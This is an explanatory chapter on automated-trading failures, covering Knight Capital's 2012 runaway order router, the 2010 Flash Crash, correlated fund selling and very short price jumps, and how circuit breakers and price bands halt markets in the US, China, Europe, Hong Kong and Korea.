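Someone could easily have opened one of these e-mails and moved on, since a message that a function abandoned nine years earlier is "disabled" hardly sounds like an emergency. In *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (Kitchen Soap, 2013), the web engineer John Allspaw asked whether the system had sent such messages before and whether the recipients trusted them. The SEC's findings don't answer either question. If similar e-mails had often arrived without consequence, staff may have learned to ignore them, much as Citigroup's traders had learned to click past a familiar warning.

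### From the opening bell to the shutdown

Outsiders noticed the problem almost immediately after the market opened at 9:30. Monitoring software at Nanex, a market-data firm, raised alarms on hundreds of securities at the opening, according to Martens (2012). NYSE officials telephoned Knight at about 9:35, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012). Some Knight employees also sent alarmed messages to managers within minutes, according to *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown* by Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced.

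Senior staff could also see from the growing position that something was wrong. The surplus shares went into the "33 Account", where Knight temporarily held trades that its systems couldn't match to an unfilled customer order. Trades from several sources ended up there, so staff couldn't quickly tell which program was responsible.

Their main monitoring tool, PMON, made this harder. It displayed positions without their limits, so only someone who already knew the 33 Account's $2 million limit could tell that the account had passed it. PMON produced no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, and some of its figures that morning were wrong.

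Knight had no procedure for an emergency like this and relied mainly on its technology staff, who searched for the fault while the router kept trading. They looked through eight sets of software before they found it, according to two people cited in Bloomberg News' *Knight Trading Loss Linked to Dormant Software*. *The Knight Capital Disaster*, which draws partly on insiders' accounts, adds that staff first suspected new and experimental trading algorithms and switched those off. Its details may be unreliable, since its writer calls the story second- or third-hand and says the router had ten servers, while the SEC counted eight.

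In one attempt to fix the problem, the staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Returning to the last version that worked is a normal response to a bad release, but the old version had been safe in July only because no orders carried the flag. On 1 August flagged orders were still coming in, and now any of the eight servers could run Power Peg in response. If the router spread these orders evenly, the share that triggered the fault rose from one in eight to all.

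Accounts differ on who stopped the trading. According to the Journal, the NYSE called several times and then decided to shut Knight off. *The Knight Capital Disaster* describes someone using a kill switch at 10:15 to stop the company's trading. The SEC said only that Knight stopped sending the orders.

### What it cost

By then the router had made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving more than 397 million shares. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion more than it had sold in 80 of the stocks. In the other 74 it was short by about $3.15 billion, meaning it had sold shares it didn't own and would have to buy later. In 37 stocks Knight accounted for more than half of the trading while the price moved by over 10%, so other investors trading them got unusually good or bad prices.

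Knight couldn't afford to hold these positions, and Goldman Sachs agreed to buy them at a discount. Knight first put its loss at $440 million. In a quarterly filing reproduced in Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems* (2012), it acknowledged substantial doubt about whether it could stay in business.

On 6 August, investors led by the investment bank Jefferies rescued the firm with $400 million in return for preferred stock convertible into about 73% of its ordinary shares. One of the investors, the automated trading firm Getco, merged with Knight in July 2013 to form KCG Holdings, according to the new company's *Knight Capital Group And GETCO Complete Merger* (2013). Virtu, the market maker from the first section, bought KCG four years later, according to Markets Media's *Virtu Closes KCG Deal* (2017).

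In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The case was the SEC's first under Rule 15c3-5, its rule on pre-trade controls (SEC, 2013). KCG also agreed to pay $13 million to settle a lawsuit by investors, according to Law360's *Fernandez v. Knight Capital Group, Inc. et al* (2012). The SEC penalty was less than 3% of the trading loss, so other firms probably learned more from the loss than from the penalty.

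### An automatic stop at $2 million

Knight made four million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,480 a second. Its gross position, the sum of its long and short positions, reached $6.65 billion, growing by an average of $2.5 million a second. The 33 Account had a $2 million gross position limit, but Knight hadn't linked the limit to anything that could stop orders. At the average rate, an automatic stop at that limit would have triggered in about 0.8 seconds.

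That calculation assumes the position grew evenly, which it probably didn't. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues reported that total NYSE trading was 12% above its recent average in the first minute and 116% above it by the third. It peaked at about six times the average at 9:58 and then fell sharply. Even if Knight's pace in the first minute was a fortieth of its average for the morning, the account would have reached $2 million in about 33 seconds, and the stop would have tripped several minutes before the NYSE called.

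The table below shows roughly how much money an earlier stop would have saved, again assuming that the position grew at a steady rate, and that the loss rose in proportion to it.

| When trading stops | Gross position | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| At the $2 million limit | $2 million | $140,000 |
| 9:31 | $148 million | $10 million |
| 9:35, about when the NYSE called | $739 million | $51 million |
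| 9:45 | $2.2 billion | $153 million |
| 10:15 | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

Connecting the limit to an automatic stop would have taken some thought. The account collected trades from several sources, so a breach wouldn't have shown which program was faulty. The stop would have had to cut off everything that fed the account, including the router, which handled at least 1% of US share trading. If harmless mismatches often took the account past $2 million, staff would soon have asked for a higher limit.

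But the limit could have been much higher and still saved the firm. At the average rate, a $100 million limit would have stopped trading after about 41 seconds, with a loss of around $7 million.

One of Knight's trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. The firm had not added a similar stop to the router.

### Were people too slow?

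Speed mattered. At the average rate, someone who spent ten seconds reading the screen would have let through nearly 15,000 trades and $25 million of new positions, so no person could have held the loss to $140,000.

But slow reactions account for only a small part of the $460 million. If someone had disconnected the router at 9:35, the loss would have been about $51 million, and probably less, because trading built up gradually. Knight had earned $187.1 million before tax in 2011, according to Knight Capital Group's *Form 10-K*. A $51 million loss would have been just over a quarter of that, and Knight would very likely have survived. Most of the damage came after the NYSE and some of Knight's staff knew that something was badly wrong.

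The SEC thought Knight's technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Without it, they looked for the fault while the router kept trading. Nobody can predict how long a diagnosis will take, but people only need to know that a router's trades may be wrong to disconnect it. A stopping rule like those in the previous section, set at, for example, $20 million in the 33 Account, would have let staff disconnect the router without knowing about Power Peg.

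Knight's staff would also have needed better information. If the 33 Account had shown the source of each trade, they might have suspected the router first and stopped only that. Without that information, the only sure way to stop the trading was to take the whole firm out of the market, which would have interrupted service to every customer.

It is less clear whether they lacked the authority to stop the trading. Some employees reported the problem to managers, which suggests that they didn't think they could stop it themselves. But the journalists relied on unnamed sources, and the SEC did not identify who was allowed to disconnect the router or whether anyone asked to. The delay baffled traders at other firms. David Lauer, who had recently left a high-speed trading firm, told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that even a minute or two would have surprised him.

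Someone who stops trading can also expect criticism. On 8 July 2015 the NYSE discovered a fault in its systems and halted trading for about three hours. MPR News' *Trading resumes on New York Stock Exchange* (2015) reported that the halt did limited harm to investors because other venues continued to trade NYSE-listed shares. Allspaw (2019) recalls that he and three colleagues sent the New York Times a letter praising the halt as a deliberate sacrifice. The newspaper rejected the letter and ran an article that, in his summary, called the halt unnecessary.

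Allspaw argued that critics blamed Knight for continuing to trade and the NYSE for halting trading. The comparison is imperfect, since Knight was losing $10 million a minute while it decided what to do and the exchange wasn't. But the NYSE's president publicly took responsibility for the halt and praised the technical staff, and employees who expect that kind of support have less reason to delay a halt.

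### Hindsight, and an earlier $7.5 million mistake

The SEC also listed chances to prevent the accident before the market opened. A test in 2005 could have revealed that Power Peg no longer counted its shares. A second person checking the installation could have found the server that had been missed. If Knight had monitored the e-mails, someone might have investigated before 9:30. The e-mails were the latest of these chances, and they began 89 minutes before the opening, so people would have had time to act on any of them.

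Allspaw objected that such statements describe what people didn't do and so can't explain what they did. The technician presumably believed that all eight servers had the new code, and an investigator would want to know why, but the SEC's job was to establish which rules Knight had broken. Allspaw noted that electronic trading has no independent accident investigator like the one for US aviation, so readers tend to treat the regulator's list of violations as the explanation.

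According to *The Knight Capital Disaster*, the technician used a script that failed to connect to one server, skipped it and still reported success. If that is right, a second person who relied on the same report would have approved the installation too. To catch the error, someone would have had to look at the software on each server.

The appeal to hindsight is a weaker defence of the missing limit on the firm's positions. A reader of Allspaw's article, who signed as JC, pointed out that Rule 15c3-5 had called for automatic capital limits well before the accident. Allspaw replied that the rule left firms to decide what limits were "appropriate". The rule did let firms choose the amount, but Knight had already chosen $2 million for the 33 Account and hadn't connected that limit to the router.

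Knight had reviewed its controls for the rule in 2011. The review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed the annual certificate, after eight senior employees had signed similar statements. The certificate mistakenly stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. The chief executive didn't notice the difference and believed that the controls complied.

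Knight had also had a warning in October 2011. It ran a disaster-recovery test over a weekend, and on Monday morning one of its market-making desks was still using the test data to quote prices. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It responded by restricting that system to market hours, making it stop quoting after a trade, and adding a check for test data to a disaster-recovery checklist.

These repairs were sensible, and one was an automatic stop, but they applied to only one system and one kind of mistake. The SEC found that Knight had not considered whether its controls could stop bad orders from any system, whatever the cause. Considering that could have led the firm to examine the router, which ten months later was losing $7.5 million every 44 seconds.

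## The 2010 Flash Crash and other failures between firms

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered in a little over half an hour. The Dow Jones index fell by about 9%, and some shares briefly traded for a penny. Knight Capital lost its money because one of its own systems was faulty, but most of the programs involved in the Flash Crash seem to have done what their owners intended.

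That September, the SEC and the CFTC, which regulates US futures markets, published a joint report on the Flash Crash. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote it at length in their study, *The Flash Crash*. The crash began in the E-mini, a future on the S&P 500 share index that trades only on CME's electronic platform. One contract was worth about $55,000 that day.

### A sale that sped up with the market

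At 2:32 p.m. in New York, with investors already nervous about economic news from Europe, the fund company Waddell & Reed began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned against a fall. It used an execution algorithm set to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time.

Over the previous three days, traders had exchanged about 5,900 contracts a minute. At that volume, the algorithm's 9 per cent setting would have had it sell about 530 a minute, and the sale would have taken well over two hours. On 6 May volume soared, and the algorithm finished in about twenty minutes, according to CME Group (2010).

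High volume usually means there are plenty of buyers, but traders can also create volume by passing the same contracts around. Suppose an investor sells 100 contracts to a fast trader, who sells them to another, and so on until five fast traders have bought them. The market records 500 contracts traded, so the algorithm sells another 45, although nobody has yet bought the first 100 to keep.

The regulators found this pattern in the last seconds of the fall, between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, when high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. A worst acceptable price, like the one in the first section's purchase of 10,000 shares, would have stopped the algorithm from selling as the price collapsed.

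### How the buyers disappeared

High-frequency traders, long-term investors and arbitrageurs bought the first contracts. The arbitrageurs bought E-minis while selling shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. This spread the selling from Chicago to the share markets. High-frequency traders hold positions only briefly, and shortly before prices reached their lowest point they sold about 2,000 of the contracts they had bought.

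By 2:45:28 the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts. Buyers' orders in the E-mini order book had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of their level at the start of the day. At its average rate, the algorithm alone would have filled all of those orders in 24 seconds.

CME's computer then paused trading for five seconds. The pause is meant to interrupt a chain of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. One such sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. If the chain would move the E-mini more than six index points, just over half a per cent at the time, the computer stops matching orders. Traders can still enter, change and cancel orders, and trading resumes with an auction.

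After the five-second pause, the price steadied, then rose. A person would need about twice that long to review one order, but programs had time to place new ones. CME credits the pause with bringing buyers back. The timing supports this, although prices had already fallen so far that some buyers might have returned anyway.

The pause did not apply to shares, and many of them kept falling. Large trading firms told the regulators that many automated systems had stopped trading when prices moved beyond preset thresholds, to give staff time to assess the market. This precaution was sensible for each firm, but so many firms took it at once that sellers had hardly any buyers.

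Only stub quotes remained in some order books. These are placeholder prices at which nobody expects to trade, such as a penny to buy or $100,000 to sell. Someone paid $100,000 for a share in the auction house Sotheby's, according to testimony to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. The exchanges later cancelled these trades, many of which came from small investors' orders. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

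### What the account records showed

As employees or contractors of the CFTC, Kirilenko and colleagues had access to records, unavailable to ordinary researchers, that identified the account on each side of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by trading volume and by how their positions changed.

The researchers first looked for intermediaries, accounts that bought and sold throughout the day but held little at any time. To qualify, an account's end-of-day position had to average no more than 5% of its trading volume, and its position during the day had to stay close to its end-of-day level. The researchers identified intermediaries from trading in the three days before the crash, so unusual behaviour on 6 May did not change an account's class.

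| Class | Who belonged to it | What happened on 6 May |
|---|---|---|
| High-frequency traders | The 16 most active intermediaries | Never held more than about 4,000 contracts, net |
| Market makers | The other intermediaries, about 190 a day | Never held more than 1,500, net |
| Fundamental buyers and sellers | Accounts whose position changed over the day by at least 15% of their volume | During the fall, sold 33,944 more than they bought |
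| Opportunistic traders | Most of the rest, including arbitrageurs | Bought most of this excess |
| Small traders | Accounts trading fewer than 10 contracts a day | Under 1% of volume |

The 16 high-frequency accounts did about a third of all trading on the earlier days, but together they would hold only a small fraction of what investors wanted to sell. Anyone judging by volume alone would have greatly overestimated how much selling the market could absorb.

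The researchers then compared second-by-second changes in the positions of high-frequency traders and market makers with changes in price. The market makers' pattern changed during the crash, but the high-frequency traders' pattern did not change significantly as prices fell. The study therefore does not support the idea that high-frequency traders suddenly started trading in ways that hurt the market.

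But their normal behaviour could still have made the fall worse. On the three days before the crash, they made 34% of the sales that took an existing buy order, but 55% of such sales among the last 100 contracts before a price drop. They often used up the last buy orders at a price, and they did much the same on 6 May. On a calm day, this moves the price slightly sooner than it otherwise would. In the crash, they were competing with the algorithm for the few buyers left, and they sold 2,000 contracts, almost twice as many as the order book could absorb by the end.

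An earlier version of the study, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues' *The Flash Crash* (2011), concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but that their responses made it worse. The published version is more cautious about cause and effect, because prices and positions influence each other. The evidence still fits the earlier conclusion, but nobody can measure how much difference the 16 accounts made, because the afternoon can't be rerun without them.

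### Disputes over the official account

CME objected to the joint report's focus on a legitimate customer. It replied that the customer's 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3% of the day's volume, that other traders didn't know the order's total size, and that the customer sold more than half of the contracts while prices were rising. During the steepest three and a half minutes of the decline, the customer accounted for under 5% of sales.

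These figures are compatible with the regulators' account, in which 40,000 of the 75,000 contracts were still unsold when prices reached their low. An algorithm that follows the previous minute's volume also falls behind when trading accelerates. If volume doubles from one minute to the next, 9% of the old volume is only 4.5% of the new. The 1.3% is less relevant, because most of the day's volume came from traders who bought and soon sold again. The algorithm sold 35,000 contracts before the low, about as many as investors' total sales minus their purchases.

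Nanex, the data firm that later spotted Knight's trades, blamed high-frequency traders. Its evidence, described in Financial Planning's *Data Firm Blames High-Frequency Traders for Flash Crash*, was that someone sold about $125 million of E-minis at 2:42, and some 25 milliseconds later someone sold more than $100 million of funds that track share indices. Nanex thought the sales were coordinated, and suspected that traders had flooded the exchanges with quotes to slow down their rivals. Executives of NYSE and Nasdaq denied the flooding and said that 25 milliseconds was ample time for a computer in one city to react to a trade in another.

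Waddell & Reed, whose share price had fallen by more than a fifth, gave Nanex its trading records, the magazine Chief Investment Officer reported. Nanex concluded that the algorithm was well behaved and did most of its selling after the crash, and argued that it only posted offers and waited for buyers to accept them. Menkveld and Yueshen, two finance researchers who also examined the seller's trades, found instead that half of its orders were market orders, which trade at once at the best available price. Even offers that wait may draw buyers away from other sellers.

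Menkveld and Yueshen's own explanation is that arbitrage between markets broke down. Normally, if a big sale lowers a share's price on one exchange, arbitrageurs buy there and sell on the others, so the seller in effect reaches buyers everywhere. When arbitrage fails, a large seller reaches only buyers on the same exchange, as Menkveld (2017) explains in *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash*. In the seconds before the crash, prices for the same share drifted unusually far apart between exchanges, and the shares where this happened first were the first to crash.

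At the worst point, the E-mini was more than 1% cheaper than SPY, although both follow the same index. INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* reports the researchers' estimate that the bad prices cost the seller between $98.6 million and $229.8 million. In the same article, Yueshen says the true cause of the crash is still unknown. US prosecutors later blamed the crash partly on Navinder Sarao, a London trader who had placed large sell orders that he meant to cancel.

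The futures sale probably mattered a great deal because it was so large compared with what intermediaries would hold. It can't explain the whole crash, since most of the sale took place while prices were recovering. The best-supported conclusion is still that there was "no one culprit", as Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart*.

### Similar funds, forced sales

Programs can also fail together over days, even when they aren't competing on speed. In August 2007 many funds that picked shares by computer suffered sudden losses at the same time. The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo gave an explanation that year. One or more large funds had to sell quickly, and their sales moved the prices of shares that similar funds also held. Those funds then had to sell too, although the funds had no formal connection with one another. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in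 Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) summarises this explanation and treats the episode as a precedent for AI agents trained on the same data.

Suppose a fund has $100 million of its own money and borrows $300 million to hold $400 million of shares. To control risk, it limits its holdings to four times its own money. If its shares fall by 2%, it loses $8 million and has $92 million left, so its limit falls to $368 million. It now holds $392 million of shares and has to sell $24 million of them. Suppose also that every $50 million of sales lowers the price by another 1%.

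| | One such fund | Five funds with the same shares |
|---|---|---|
| First fall in price | 2% | 2% |
| Forced sales | $24 million | $120 million |
| Second fall | 0.5% | 2.4% |
| Forced sales | $5 million | $132 million |
| Third fall | 0.1% | 2.6% |

With one fund, the selling soon stops, but with five funds obeying the same prudent limit, each price fall is larger than the last. A firm's own tests miss this kind of danger. Khandani and Lo couldn't see the funds' holdings and had to infer much of what happened from simulated portfolios.

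A shared source of information can have the same effect as shared holdings. In 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House, and another flash crash followed.

### Price jumps too fast for people

Much smaller crashes are common. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for very short crashes and spikes. They counted an event when a share's price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8% in total, all in under 1.5 seconds.

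The researchers found 18,520 events, or at least a dozen per trading day across the market. Two of their examples lasted 25 milliseconds, about a ninth of the time a person takes to press a button. Shorter events were much more common. Crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds also had a different pattern of sizes from longer ones. The researchers compare that duration with the time a chess grandmaster needs to notice that her king is in checkmate.

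Their explanation is crowding. In their model, each trader chooses among strategies that respond to the last *m* price movements. The model has 2^(m+1) distinct strategies. A very fast program has time to consider only a little information, so *m* is small. If *m* is 3, there are 16 strategies, so 160 traders would average ten on each and often buy or sell together without intending to. If *m* is 9, there are 1,024 strategies and little crowding. Quadrupling the number of traders roughly quadruples the typical price swing in a crowded market, but only doubles it in an uncrowded one.

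The model reproduces frequent sudden jumps, but the researchers didn't know who had made the trades and acknowledged that other explanations were possible. One of the researchers, Eric Hunsader, worked for Nanex.

Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) dispute the cause in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*. They applied almost the same definition to 100 heavily traded US shares and found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. A third of the 2021 events occurred on 28 January, when traders who had bet against certain companies rushed to buy back those companies' shares. Of that day's events, 444 were in American Airlines shares.

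Most of the events came just after the market opened at 9:30 or after it closed at 4:00, when order books are thin. The spread between buying and selling prices usually widened beforehand, and the biggest jumps tended to follow small amounts of trading. In many events, a single jump in the quotes accounted for much of the price change. This looks more like one order reaching a gap in the book than many programs reacting to each other. Anyone can create such a gap by cancelling orders, and a person could set off the jump with one large purchase.

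Thin order books probably explain more of these events than crowding does, because Henrichs and colleagues observed the widening gaps, while Johnson and colleagues inferred the crowding from a model. But Henrichs and colleagues also lacked complete order books, and they don't rule out other causes. The two explanations can also overlap if similar programs cancel their orders for the same reason. These events end before anyone could intervene, whatever the cause.

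### US government bonds, 15 October 2014

On 15 October 2014, the interest rate on ten-year US government bonds dropped by 0.16 percentage points and rebounded between 9:33 and 9:45 am, an exceptional move in one of the world's most heavily traded markets. Five US agencies examined the trading records and found no single cause, whereas investigators of the Flash Crash had a large sale to examine. As far as anyone can tell, better-designed selling algorithms would not have prevented an event like this. Kirilenko and colleagues suggest that such episodes may be part of a "new normal" in automated markets.

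### Who could see the whole market

On 6 May 2010, someone monitoring the order at Waddell & Reed's broker would have seen an algorithm selling 9% of trading volume, as instructed. The risk staff at a high-frequency firm would have seen a small position, and a market maker's staff would have seen a program that had stopped safely. CME knew which accounts were trading E-minis, but not what the same firms were doing in shares.

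The regulators couldn't see everything either. In their *Preliminary Findings* that May, CFTC and SEC staff explained that trading data from different venues were neither standardised nor fully automated. They needed almost five months after the crash, until 30 September, to publish their full findings, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

Menkveld and Yueshen propose watching for unusual price differences between venues, which a computer could do for many securities at once. They developed the idea by studying a crash that had already happened, so this method might raise many false alarms in ordinary trading. A warning would also be dangerous if individual firms had it, because a market maker that expected a crash within seconds would withdraw its quotes, leaving even fewer buyers.

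An exchange or regulator could use the same warning to pause trading for everyone, so that no firm would gain by leaving first. CME did this for one futures contract, but most trading in the underlying shares continued. In 2010, US exchanges had a rule for halting the whole market, but the Dow did not fall far enough to trigger it.

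## Circuit breakers that halt a whole market

A circuit breaker is a rule that pauses trading in one security or a whole market when prices move too far. US exchanges adopted a market-wide one in 1988, after the crash of October 1987, but before 2020 it had stopped trading on only one day, in 1997. It did not stop trading on 6 May 2010 because the Dow fell by less than the 10% needed to trigger a halt. Afterwards the consensus was that a halt would have helped, according to IEX's *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers part 1* (2020), and the exchanges lowered the first trigger to 7%. They also replaced the Dow with the broader S&P 500, which made it easier to halt shares and futures together.

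### When the whole market stops

Each day's triggers depend on where the S&P 500 closed the day before. After a close of 7,500, they would be:

| Fall | Index level | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 6,975 | Trading stops for at least 15 minutes |
| 13% | 6,525 | Trading stops for at least 15 minutes |
| 20% | 6,000 | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

Under the rules in NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024), the first two triggers can halt trading only between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m., and each can do so only once a day. If the index falls to 6,975 at 11:00, recovers after the halt and falls to 6,975 again at noon, trading continues unless the index falls further to 6,525.

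NYSE's exchanges stop trading when they receive a message from the central processors that combine prices from all US exchanges, according to the CTA Plan's *SIP Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Overview* (2020). Nobody at an exchange has to judge whether the fall is serious enough to halt trading. NYSE's options markets also stop, and they cancel any trade made after the trigger.

People choose the triggers and study the results. According to the SEC, NYSE's proposal to make the rule permanent requires the exchanges to report within six months on any halt and to review the rule after market falls of 5%.

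### A moving band for each share

In May 2010 some shares fell much further than the index. The exchanges first responded with trading pauses for individual shares, then replaced those with price bands (Federal Register, *Joint Industry Plan Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment*, 2019). The price bands, known as limit up-limit down, started as a pilot that the SEC approved in 2012 and became permanent in 2019.

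The band surrounds a reference price, which is normally the average price of trades over the past five minutes. Under the exchanges' joint LULD Plan, the band for an S&P 500 share priced above $3 extends 5% on either side. If the reference price is $50, the share can trade only between $47.50 and $52.50. Most smaller companies' shares have a 10% band, and the 5% bands double in the last 25 minutes of the day.

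Suppose bad news arrives and sellers cut their prices until the lowest offer is $47.50 and the highest bid is below that. The share then enters a limit state for up to 15 seconds. If buyers take every share on offer at $47.50, or the sellers withdraw them, normal trading resumes. Otherwise the share's main exchange declares a five-minute pause, which it can extend by another five. A person could check only one order in those 15 seconds, so computers usually determine whether the pause happens.

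The band follows the price, but the processors update it only when the average changes by at least 1%. If the average falls to $49.40, the band moves to between $46.93 and $51.87. A share that lost 1% every five minutes would be down 20% in under two hours without reaching the edge of its band. The rule is meant for sudden moves, and it would have blocked the trades at a penny and at $100,000 in May 2010.

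If the best bid is $47.20, below the band, and the lowest offer is $48.10, nobody can trade at either price unless a new order arrives, but the share is not in a limit state. The main exchange then has discretion to declare a pause if trading looks abnormal.

### Auctions in Europe, bands in Hong Kong

European exchanges mostly use volatility auctions instead. When the next trade in a share would fall outside a set range around recent prices, the exchange's computer replaces continuous trading with a batch auction lasting a few minutes. If a share is trading at €50 and a large sale would take it to €47, the seller has to wait while other people and programs decide whether to pay more. If they decide not to, the auction can still end at €47.

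Each European exchange usually runs its own interruptions, so a share paused on one may still trade on another, whereas a US pause applies on every exchange. Hong Kong limits prices instead of stopping trading. When the next trade in a major share would be too far from its price five minutes earlier, the exchange allows trading only within a fixed price band for five minutes, as Lee (2026) explains in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*. This gives traders time to reconsider, and anyone who needs to sell still can within the band.

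### What people can do in fifteen minutes

During a halt, traders and their programs can still enter, change and cancel most kinds of order on a share's main exchange. But nothing trades until the halt ends, so a program gains nothing by being a few microseconds faster.

At ten seconds per order, one person can check 90 orders in 15 minutes. A market maker with 2,000 quotes in 1,000 shares, as in the earlier example, would need 23 people to approve them all in that time. Firms are more likely to spend the time on larger questions, such as whether a price feed is correct, or whether to restart a program that stopped itself when prices moved too far.

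*Critical Market Crashes* sets out another argument for halts, which is that they give brokers time to telephone clients for new instructions or more collateral. This could matter a great deal when investors have borrowed to buy shares. The fund in the previous section had to sell $24 million of shares after a 2% fall, because it limited its holdings to four times its own money. A program that enforces the limit can't raise more money, but if the fund's owners put in another $6 million during a halt, the fund would be within its limit again and wouldn't have to sell anything.

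The same pause hurts an investor who needs cash immediately. *Critical Market Crashes* also notes that France, Switzerland and Israel had strict circuit breakers in 1987 and still suffered some of the largest losses. This is weak evidence about halts, because countries with volatile markets may be more likely to adopt strict rules.

### How an auction sets the new price

Trading restarts with an auction on each share's main exchange. Take a share that closed at $50 yesterday and was trading at $46.50 when the market stopped. By the end of the halt, traders have sent in enough orders to make these totals:

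| Price | Shares buyers want | Shares sellers offer | Shares that would trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| $46.00 | 15,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| $46.50 | 9,000 | 12,000 | 9,000 |
| $47.00 | 5,000 | 17,000 | 5,000 |

More shares can trade at $46.50 than at any other price, so that becomes the price for everyone. Buyers want 9,000 shares at that price and get all of them. Sellers who would have accepted less sell all 8,000 of theirs, and those who asked for exactly $46.50 sell 1,000 of their 4,000.

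The exchange publishes the imbalance between buy and sell orders while orders are still coming in. A pension fund manager who sees 3,000 unsold shares at $46.50 has time to decide they are cheap and bid for them. In continuous trading, the price might have fallen below that before she noticed.

On NYSE Arca, an electronic exchange in the same group, the auction price must fall within a set range. If it doesn't, the computer widens the range and tries again five minutes later. On the NYSE itself, a designated market maker, the modern successor to the specialist, can run the auction by computer or take over by hand in difficult conditions. An auction run by hand may finish after the 15 minutes are up, a delay the NYSE evidently thinks is worth accepting for a person's judgement.

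### China's four days

China introduced a market-wide breaker in January 2016 after steep falls the year before. If the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, moved 5% from its previous close, trading stopped for 15 minutes. A move of 7% ended trading for the day. The index hit both limits on 4 January, the rule's first day, and again on 7 January, when trading ended within half an hour of the opening. The market lost more than 10% in four trading days, and the authorities suspended the rule on 8 January.

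China's two triggers were only two percentage points apart. When trading resumed after the first halt, anyone who wanted to sell that day knew that one more small fall would stop them. The US triggers are six and seven points apart, and trading ends early for the day only after a fall of 20%. China's experience is therefore a better argument against setting triggers so close together than against halts in general.

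### The four US halts of March 2020

As the pandemic spread, US trading stopped on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, each time after a 7% fall. The halts did not reverse the losses. The S&P 500 closed down 7.6% on 9 March and 9.5% on 12 March, according to Fortune's *Shut down! Why the world's stock markets kept going quiet last week* (2020). The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy quotes the NYSE's finding that on three of the four days, the market stayed near the 7% level for most of the session after the halt. On the other day, 16 March, it went on to fall almost twice as far.

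*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* used detailed records of trades and quotes around the halts. Immediately after trading resumed, prices were more volatile and spreads were wider, which made trading more expensive. But volume rose, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. Overall, the study concludes that the halts helped stabilise the market.

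A more favourable study by the World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, found that after the halts, returns stabilised on average, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative. Exchanges have an interest in showing that their own rules work. Both studies also had only four halts to examine, all from the same ten days. Every US share stopped at once, so no similar US share kept trading to show what would have happened without a halt.

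Three of the halts came within minutes of the opening. James Angel, a finance professor, told IFLR's *PRIMER* that this made no sense, because the market had been closed all night and had only just held an auction. One solution would be to measure the fall from the opening auction instead of the previous close. The exchanges studied the question at the SEC's request, and their *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021) advised against changing the rule to prevent early halts. Angel's objection seems right if a halt is meant to give people time to think, since they had already had all night. But an early halt can still help if the opening price itself sets off forced sales.

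Price bands can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, a sharp fall at the opening set off pauses in hundreds of US shares and exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. The pauses often kept arbitrageurs from trading both a fund and its shares, and the prices of some funds fell far below the value of their holdings.

### Korea's repeated halts in 2026

South Korea has had many more cases this year. Its exchange has two kinds of halt, and the first applies only to programme trading in baskets of shares.

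| | Sidecar | Circuit breaker |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | Programme orders in the direction of the move | All share trading |
| Trigger on the main market | Index futures move 5% for at least a minute | Index falls by 8% |
| Length | 5 minutes | 20 minutes |

By late September the exchange had used the sidecar 32 times on the KOSDAQ and 49 times on its larger main market, the KOSPI, compared with 26 times in all of 2008 (Im, *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?*, 2026). On 6 November it used a circuit breaker for the tenth time that year, stopping KOSPI trading at 9:03 a.m. (The Korea Times, *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off*, 2026). On 23 November it stopped programme trading for the second session in a row, when the index was down 5.11% (The Korea Times, *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall*, 2026).

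The sidecar comes closer than any US rule to stopping computer trading while letting people continue. Individual investors can still trade shares, and the futures market stays open. On 28 and 29 July the exchange stopped programme selling early in the day, but prices kept falling until the circuit breaker halted trading for everyone. The same thing happened on the KOSDAQ on 15 October. The Korea Times' *KRX issues buy-side sidecar amid KOSDAQ's sharp increase* (2026) reported that the index closed more than 7% down that day and rose so fast the next day that the exchange suspended programme buying.

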